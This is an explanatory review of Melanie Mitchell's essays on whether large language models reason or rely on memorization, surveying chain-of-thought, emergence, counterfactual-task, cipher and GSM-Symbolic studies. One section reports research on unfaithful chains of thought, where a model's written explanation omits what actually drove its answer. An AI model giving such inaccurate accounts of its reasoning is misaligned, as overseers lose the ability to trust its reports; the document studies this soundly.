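# Melanie Mitchell's essays on whether large language models can reason, and what later models showed

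## The question Mitchell asked in 2023 and its bearing on general AI

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They solve mathematics problems, write computer code and explain their answers in fluent prose. Researchers disagree about whether they do so by reasoning or mostly by reusing patterns from the text they learned from. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction, analogy-making and reasoning in people and machines. She took up the question in two essays in *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, her newsletter for general readers. The first, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, had appeared by 12 September 2023, when a personal blog post of the same title (2023) recommended it. The second, *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, followed on 21 October 2024.

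The dispute starts from how these models learn. Software first splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the GPT family of models, the network receives a passage without its last token and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct token more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Nobody gives the network the rules of arithmetic or logic during this stage, so if it can add afterward, it picked up that ability while learning to predict text.

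Mitchell used "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, induction, abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning often chains several inferences together. It also requires abstraction, the ability to apply what was learned beyond the examples that taught it, and her argument rests on this requirement. In her example, someone who can reason about addition can solve 23+37 and any other sum. If they learned to add in base 10 and know about other number bases, they can quickly learn to add in those too. In base 10 the answer to 23+37 is 60. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits give 61. The procedure has barely changed, but a system that had only stored common sums would still answer 60.

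### The evidence for emergent reasoning

By 2023 there was a good deal of evidence that LLMs could do something like this. Mitchell singled out a Google paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), as one of the most influential. Wei, Wang and colleagues changed only the prompt. They put eight solved problems before each new question and included the intermediate steps of each solution, where earlier prompts had given only the answers. The model then wrote out its own steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

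Their control experiments showed that the gain depended on working through the steps before answering. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra computation but no content, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompting. It was also about the same when the steps came after the answer. Another test is closer to Mitchell's question than the word problems are. The researchers showed the model how to join the last letters of two-word names, then gave it names of three and four words. Ordinary prompting failed. With a chain of thought, the larger models succeeded fairly often, though less often than on two-word names. They generalized beyond the examples in the prompt, but only modestly, since the prompt had already spelled out the procedure.

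Kojima, Gu and colleagues then dropped the solved examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The added sentence contains no information about any particular problem, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to solve the problems. There was no such gain on commonsense questions.

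These scores were out of date by the time of Mitchell's second essay, in which she reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 solved around 95% of GSM8K without special prompting. In 2023 she called the effect of such prompting dramatic and noted that nobody had definitively explained it. She also pointed out that writing a worked example often requires already knowing how to solve the problem, a difficulty that the step-by-step sentence avoids. And she doubted that the written steps are always faithful to the process that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues had left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

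### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

A second body of evidence concerned model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. Three-digit addition became a standard example. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports 1% accuracy for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

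Word in Context, a test of word meaning, also shows why such jumps impressed people. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the reason. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance because it was bigger, without the changes the GPT-3 team had suggested. If scale alone could produce abilities that nobody had trained for or foreseen, general reasoning might be among them.

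Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suggested that the jumps come from how tests are scored. Suppose that the probability *p* of a model getting a single token right rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows, and that a test counts an answer as correct only if all *L* of its tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy on the test is about *p*^*L*. The table shows this accuracy for equal steps in *p*.

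| Chance that each token is right (*p*) | Expected wrong tokens in a 10-token answer | Exact-match accuracy, 5 tokens | Exact-match accuracy, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

For the ten-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like no ability on a small test. The same increase from 0.8 to 1.0 lifts accuracy from 11% to 100%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one for each 0.1 increase in *p*. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they needed only the rough shape of the curve.

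"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped under exact-match scoring but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, had appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper disputed some claimed cases of emergence but did not deny that emergence could happen.

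Others have replied that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Token edits are also an odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues observe that a model which gives 2724 for 4237+5487 is one edit away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad knowledge tests improves sharply once a model's prediction error in training drops below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that may reconcile some of these findings. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into a cluster that failed and a cluster that succeeded. Each run seems to jump, even though the share of successful runs rises smoothly. *Agentic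 Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

Mitchell's first essay opens with a debate over whether LLMs have humanlike reasoning abilities or whether their skills are "a mirage", but Schaeffer and colleagues used that word for the sharpness of the jump. The argument about suddenness therefore settles less of Mitchell's question than the shared word suggests. A model could learn a real procedure for addition gradually, or suddenly learn a shortcut, a surface regularity that happens to give right answers, so the shape of the curve doesn't show which it learned.

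Mitchell later took much the same position. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that test scores alone, whether they rise smoothly or abruptly, cannot establish emergence as physicists and biologists use the word. That would take evidence that a new and simpler organization inside the network explains its behaviour. The paper's closest example is a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in it, though another group judged this to be closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it cannot adapt to a new kind of problem. In their view, LLMs show emergent capability at best, and emergent intelligence remains unproven.

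### What follows if LLMs reason, and if they do not

Mitchell explained why the question matters in a paragraph of her 2023 essay that she reprinted in 2024. She wrote that if robust, general-purpose reasoning has emerged in LLMs, this "bolsters the claim" that they are an important step towards trustworthy general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. If they instead rely primarily on memorization and pattern-matching, she wrote, they will not generalize, and people cannot trust them on "out of distribution" tasks, which are not sufficiently similar to those in the training data.

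The reasoning behind the paragraph can be pieced together from the rest of Mitchell's essay. Reasoning, by definition, carries over to new cases. A high score on a familiar kind of problem could come from reasoning or from having seen that problem, or a close relative of it, in training. Only unfamiliar problems can show which, and a system used in the real world will keep encountering them. Mitchell makes all of these points, though she puts the last one less bluntly, writing that a lack of robustness would be "a big concern" for real-world use.

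Mitchell wrote that robust general-purpose reasoning would bolster the claim that LLMs are a route to general AI, which is weaker than saying it would prove the claim. A model that reasoned robustly only in mathematics would not meet her first condition. Her second condition concerns whether a model that leans on memorization can be trusted. It does not imply that such a model is useless or that LLMs are a dead end, and Mitchell did not claim either. There is also a wide range between the two cases, since she accepted that memorization and reasoning can coexist in one model.

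Neither essay gives a date for general AI or a probability that LLMs will lead to it. Mitchell ends the second by noting that there is no consensus. She writes that it "remains to be seen" whether over-reliance on memorized patterns would doom approaches like OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write long chains of thought.

Her reluctance to forecast fits her earlier work. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell wrote that AI had swung several times between "AI springs" of optimism and investment and "AI winters" of disappointment. She attributed the cycle partly to a poor understanding of intelligence, and described four fallacies that lead researchers to overconfident predictions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarizes a talk she gave with the same title as her paper. The first fallacy in the talk was that narrow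 AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that progress in any one domain is progress towards general AI. Mitchell applies the same caution to LLMs in her 2023 essay. A rising score on word problems is a step towards general intelligence only if the ability behind it transfers.

The two conditionals yield predictions that later evidence can test. Mitchell herself predicted that a model driven largely by memorization will not be robust when a task differs from the versions it was trained on. Her number-base example also implies, though she did not spell it out, that a model that reasons should lose little or no accuracy when a change makes the task rarer but no harder. Counterfactual tasks, such as addition in base 9, make this kind of change.

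Neither essay includes predictions about later models, so the ones here are inferences. Benchmark scores should rise under both explanations, since a bigger model trained on more data has also memorized more. The gap in scores between common and rare versions of the same task should help distinguish the two. If memorization mostly explains the scores, the gap should persist wherever training data is sparse, and testers should be able to reopen it by using stranger variants. If reasoning mostly explains them, the gap should shrink on all kinds of tasks, including problems written after the training data was collected. However, once researchers publish an altered test, it can end up in the next model's training data, and the gap on that test may then close under either explanation. A fair comparison across generations of models therefore needs fresh variants each time.

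## The 2023 essay: evidence on memorization and counterfactual tasks

In 2023, much of the case that language models can reason rested on the steps they wrote before answering. Mitchell therefore began *Can Large Language Models Reason?* by asking whether those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. She pointed out that training teaches a model to write plausible text but doesn't require it to describe its own workings accurately.

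### Whether the written steps explain the answer

Mitchell cited two studies. In one, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples that biased them towards a particular answer. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answer followed the bias, but its written explanation gave another reason and never mentioned the examples.

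Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the same problem by altering a model's chains of thought. They collected chains from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, then cut some short, inserted mistakes into others, reworded some and replaced some with rows of dots. If a model gives the same answer after most of its chain is removed, the answer probably didn't depend on the missing steps. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Writing out the steps also raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science set was 96% with or without them. Rewording the chains barely affected accuracy, and dots gave no benefit, so where the steps helped, their content seems to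 have mattered.

Mitchell also quoted the finding that larger models are less faithful on most of these tasks. Lanham and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often a model changed its answer when it could write a chain of thought first. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The researchers note that the larger model may be able to answer without the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found another problem with the measure: weak models tend to favour one answer letter, so they repeat it with or without a chain and are scored as unfaithful. After a correction for this habit, their high unfaithfulness scores became low.

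Researchers have since asked the same question about reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes two results from 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in several open models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly lowered accuracy.

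Other comparisons favor reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same general tendency, but warns that findings may conflict because researchers use different methods and models.

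In 2026, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought improve results but don't necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer, and that they contain a lot of removable text. This undermines the argument that we can see models reasoning in the text they write. It does not show that the models are matching patterns, because a network could work out an answer internally and then write a redundant or misleading account of it. To tell whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns, researchers have to change the problems and see what happens to the answers.

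### Common numbers and old programming problems

If a model has learned to multiply, it should handle 23 about as well as 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, checked this on three models whose training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in it. They then asked the models to multiply and add, with first numbers below 100 and second numbers up to 50. Their measure was a performance gap:

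gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J, the largest model at 6 billion parameters, got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. For addition it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher on problems with 24 than on problems with 23. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model was trained on many examples of them.

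This is a correlation, and frequency may not explain all of it. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common and easy to multiply by. The gap nearly vanished on one task, converting decades to years, where the model only has to add a zero. It seems to have learned that rule properly. GPT-J is also very small by current standards. However, the 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* cites work from 2024 in which newer models still did arithmetic partly by surface patterns and rules of thumb, and struggled with the middle digits of answers. The survey adds that developers now mostly hand arithmetic to external tools, which has drawn attention away from what the models can do unaided.

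Mitchell's starkest example came from a Twitter post by Horace He, whom she describes as an undergraduate researcher at Cornell. On a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 solved all 10 problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the 10 published afterwards. The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If all 20 problems had been equally hard and GPT-4 had solved a random ten, the chance of all ten being the older ones would be 1 in 184,756. Unless the newer problems were harder, the natural explanation is Mitchell's, that GPT-4 had memorized problems from its training data.

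That result no longer describes the best systems. The Decoder (2025), in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, where the best human team solved 11. The organizers write new problems for the contest, so the system could not have stored their solutions. It may have known many of the standard techniques, as the human contestants did, but it still had to recognize which ones applied and combine them into working programs. The sharp divide between old and new problems that He found in GPT-4 has therefore disappeared in competitive programming. However, contest problems are a heavily practised genre, so success on new ones is weaker evidence about tasks with unfamiliar rules.

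### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Mitchell gave the most space to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which examines how language models handle unfamiliar rules. The study paired each of 11 familiar tasks with at least one "counterfactual" version that requires the same reasoning under a less common rule.

The sum 27+62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, 7+2 makes nine, which is written 10, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2+6+1 makes nine again, which gives 100. A model that ignored the instruction to work in base 9 would answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because that base has no digit 9. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, chosen so that the base-10 answer was always wrong in the other bases.

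A low score on the altered version could mean that the model had misread the instructions, so the researchers added an easier question about each altered rule, called a counterfactual comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one, which requires carrying at the right point. For programming, they invented a language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In a list of "orange" and "banana", item 1 is "banana" in Python and "orange" in the new language. They asked for one or more characters from a short string as the check, and for the output of whole programs as the main task. For chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. They asked where those pieces stood as the check, and whether a four-move opening was legal as the main task.

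The table gives accuracy for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, with the instruction to think step by step.

| Task and altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Running Python code, lists numbered from one | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Legality of chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
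| Logical deduction, premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| The card game SET, one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the counterfactual chess task, where guessing would score 50%. Its score fell much less in logic. Mitchell described its score on ordinary Python as very high, which is generous for 73.5%, but the fall to 24.8% on the counterfactual version supports her point.

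Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 might be slightly harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average. Comparing their results for base 8 and base 9 mostly avoids this problem. Addition follows the same procedure in both, but only base 8 is common in computing. After one worked example, GPT-4 scored 97.3% in base 8 and 48.1% in base 9. The obvious explanation is that it was more familiar with base 8.

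The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence against pure memorization. With 16 worked examples, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. The examples were not the test questions, so GPT-4 must have picked up something general from them. Stored answers also cannot explain its 83.4% accuracy on four-digit sums in base 10, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. It more likely had a procedure for addition that was tied to base 10 and adapted poorly to other bases. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the models as relying on narrow procedures that do not transfer. They also found that models and problem types with higher scores under the usual rules generally had higher scores under the altered ones. They took this as a sign that some reasoning does carry over, and concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".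 Mitchell quoted that conclusion, and her argument depends only on the weaker claim that memorization accounts for much of the models' performance.

Later tests of arithmetic in unusual bases cover smaller open models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, problems in bases 10 and 7 with numbers of up to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of problems. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the unfamiliar base can explain only part of that difference. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32, which suggests it had a usable procedure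 but applied it unreliably.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' addition prompt on small reasoning models and prints some of the responses. For 66+50 in base 7, the responses include both the correct answer, 146, which the model confirmed by converting the numbers to base 10 and back, and the base-10 sum, 116. Neither paper repeats all 11 tasks on a leading 2026 model, which would be the most direct test of whether the gap has closed.

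*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) shows a large gap in stronger reasoning models, but uses the word "counterfactual" in a stricter sense. In its harder questions, a model must first infer hidden facts from what a program did, then work out what would have happened under a change. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they only had to apply a change, but scored below 50% when they also had to make the inference. Because the harder questions add a step, the drop is evidence of weak reasoning more than of memorization.

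### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Mitchell's essay also mentions tests that vary an analogy task, and she took part in the dispute over them herself. The task comes from her early work with Douglas Hofstadter. In one example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must say what i j k l should change to. Most people say i j k m, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates a new set of such puzzles. In some, they had to apply the rule to numbers, longer strings or reversed sequences. GPT-3 did better overall than the students, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

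The ordinary alphabet appears throughout training data, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used invented alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters, or used lists of symbols, and showed the new alphabet in the prompt. For example, if e and m trade places, m follows d and e follows l. So if a b c d changes to a b c m, i j k l should change to i j k e. Lewis and Mitchell gave the same problems to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

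On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The difference was smaller on more complex puzzles because people and models both did poorly even with the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell ran similar tests on grids of digits with one entry missing. Moving the blank away from its usual corner greatly reduced the models' accuracy but did not change people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either, which suggests that unfamiliar material does not always make these models fail.

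Webb and colleagues had already answered an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argued that shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. To find the next letter, a model has to locate a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models are bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, the difficulty went away. On this account, the model had understood the analogy but miscounted.

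Comprehension checks in Lewis and Mitchell's later study partly address whether difficulty with counting explains the models' failures. They asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in the invented alphabets, and accuracy was generally quite high. So difficulty with counting alone does not easily explain failures on puzzles that need only the next letter. It is a more persuasive explanation for puzzles that skip letters, and a model may also manage a step in isolation but fail when it has to combine that step with others. The disagreement is partly about what to test. Webb and colleagues set out to show that a model can grasp a puzzle's rule, which it has done if it writes a correct program for the puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell were asking whether a model on its own is as robust as a person, and the GPT models they tested were not.

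### Whether people do any better

Many psychological studies have found that people, too, reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones, and one group of AI researchers argued that LLMs show the same "content effects." If so, doing worse on counterfactual tasks would hardly show that a model isn't reasoning, unless it also shows that people aren't.

Mitchell accepted the psychological findings but argued that people can, at least in some cases, reason abstractly when they have the time and incentive, and can adapt what they know to wholly new situations. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguished competence from performance. They suggested that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but could manage them with enough time to think and revise, though they did not test people on their 11 tasks.

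Lewis and Mitchell tested people, and their results support her on the simple letter puzzles but less so on the complex ones, where people struggled too. The conditions were also unequal, which matters for her answer. Participants received $7 for 14 puzzles in a session expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, and had to pass attention checks to be paid. The GPT models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, because the study set out to examine claims about that kind of prompting. If people need time to reason abstractly, a fair comparison should give the models time too. Wu and colleagues did so to a limited extent with step-by-step prompts, and large gaps remained. Reasoning models, which can work at length before answering, allow a much better test.

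## The October 2024 essay: ciphers, altered word problems and later re-tests

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. A month later Mitchell returned to the question of whether language models can reason in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, which discusses three papers. The papers examine which problems a model gets wrong as well as how many, because a system that reasons should fail on different problems than one that relies on memorization.

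### Traces of next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. Because language models are trained to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression), they expected the models to favour probable text even where probability should make no difference.

One task was to reverse a list of words. GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 53% of the time when it was an improbable jumble, even though the procedure is the same. McCoy and colleagues call this sensitivity to output probability. They attribute it to the model producing likely text when it is uncertain how to get from the input to the answer. To check, they put slightly odd sentences into a simple cipher and asked GPT-4 to decode them. It turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own",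 and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". This tendency helps when a user has made a typing error, but it can cause errors in tasks with one exact answer.

The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the cipher, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the improbable ones.

The third effect, sensitivity to task frequency, is closest to Mitchell's concern and resembles what Wu and colleagues found with altered rules. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. In a large collection of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% when sorting numbers in those orders, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.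 GPT-4 also scored 33% at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but zero at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

The same group, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), tested o1 soon after its release and found, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, that most of the task-frequency gap had closed. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning on the rare versions of two tasks, including acronyms, where its accuracy hardly differed.

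o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the correct answer was. In decoding ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4's had ranged from 13% to 51%, so o1 was much better throughout, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was no narrower. A model that reasons should be only slightly less accurate when a task or answer is rare. o1 came close to this on rare tasks but fell far short on improbable answers.

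### Four ways to decode a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than others, because introductions to ciphers often use 1 and 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2.

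Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked what changes when a model writes out its steps. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 a worked example, then had them decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. They considered four ways a model might decode the strings. Each method predicts a different pattern of errors, and one model can combine several methods.

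| Way of solving the cipher | Predicted pattern | Result for GPT-4 with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning: exact rules, applied without error | 100% at every shift | 32% on average |
| Noisy reasoning: the right rules, but any step can go wrong | Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises | Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, then recovered towards shift 25 |
| Memorization: recall of ciphers seen in training | High accuracy at common shifts, above all 13 | A peak at 13 |
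| Probabilistic reasoning: a preference for likely answers | Higher accuracy when the answer is a common word | At a shift of 13, 70% for common words and 26% for nonsense strings |

The alphabet works as a circle, so a model can undo a shift of *n* by going back *n* places or forward 26 − *n*. By the shorter route:

steps per letter = min(*n*, 26 − *n*)

A shift of 25 takes one step, a shift of 20 takes six and a shift of 13 takes thirteen, the most of any. If each step independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, a seven-letter word would come out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1, 43% at 12 and 40% at 13, and accuracy would climb back to 93% at 25. Step-by-step errors should therefore make 13 the hardest shift. But GPT-4 did better at 13 than at the shifts on either side of it, probably because that shift appeared so often in its training data.

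The peak at a shift of 13 came from GPT-4's final answers, which were often right even when its written steps were wrong. For common words at a shift of 4, the letters it wrote out spelled the right word in 26 cases out of 100, and its final answer was right in 53. At a shift of 13, the letters were right less often, in 16 cases, as noisy reasoning predicts, but the final answer was right in 70. GPT-4 probably recalled the cipher directly or turned nearly correct letters into a likely word. It still needed to write the letters, since accuracy fell back to about the level of ordinary prompting when the researchers had it write asterisks instead.

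Memorization cannot fully explain these results either. Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts, and writing out the steps raised its average to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. It evidently had a method that worked for any shift, but it applied the method unreliably to letters and relied on familiar ciphers and words. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that models show both memorization and a noisy kind of genuine reasoning. Mitchell found the results intriguing but noted that they covered only one task, and she hoped to see similar studies of others.

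### Word problems with new names and numbers

The third paper she discusses, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), deals with GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The researchers, most of them at Apple, thought that some of these questions might have leaked into training data. They turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for names and numbers to fill from a list or a range. They generated 50 new questions from each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions that required the same reasoning as the originals. In a separate test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer.

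The table shows accuracy for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on the questions with new names and numbers than on the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues said could mean that the models had seen the originals in training. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions, with a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets. The researchers took this variation as a sign that models match patterns and do not reason formally. Mitchell noted that the drop from the original questions was minimal for the best models, such as GPT-4o.

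Both conclusions soon ran into statistical objections. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024), Desi Ivanova and two co-authors calculated how much variation chance alone would produce. Suppose that a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of correct answers out of 100 then follows a binomial distribution:

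standard deviation = √(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For Gemma2-9B, *p* is about 0.79, which gives an expected standard deviation of 4.1 points and a typical gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 scores. The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points. For GPT-4o, the expected figure is 2.2 points and the observed figure is 1.9. Both models' scores varied less than this simple calculation predicts, so the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking needs no special explanation. The scores probably varied less because some templates are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard.

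Ivanova and co-authors also argued that the new questions were harder. One original question involved 62 toys, while its template allowed only numbers between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this template right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from one template. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than one point.

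Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this problem. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the new questions. For problems with four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but its score fell by nearly eight. Harder arithmetic therefore seems to explain only some of the decline.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models, all with downloadable weights. Their statistical model accounted for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in accuracy for 8 of the 20 models, before correcting for the number of tests. They confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers, and after they adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.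 Asking for the solution as Python code, or rewording the worked examples, removed the effect in most of the eight. For two models, Gemma2-9B and the mathematics model Mathstral-7B, they could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

With only 100 original questions, chance can move a score by several points. A real fall of that size could easily go undetected, so a model may have been affected even if its result was not statistically significant. Ivanova and co-authors found weak evidence of an overall decline when they tested seven models together. Długosz and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters and none released after the original study, so their results do not directly show how leading systems would perform.

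In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so chance should play almost no part. Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard even when only the names changed. This is a fair complaint about robustness, but it does not show that the model was matching patterns, because a noisy reasoner like the one Prabhakar and colleagues describe would also sometimes get a question right and sometimes get it wrong.

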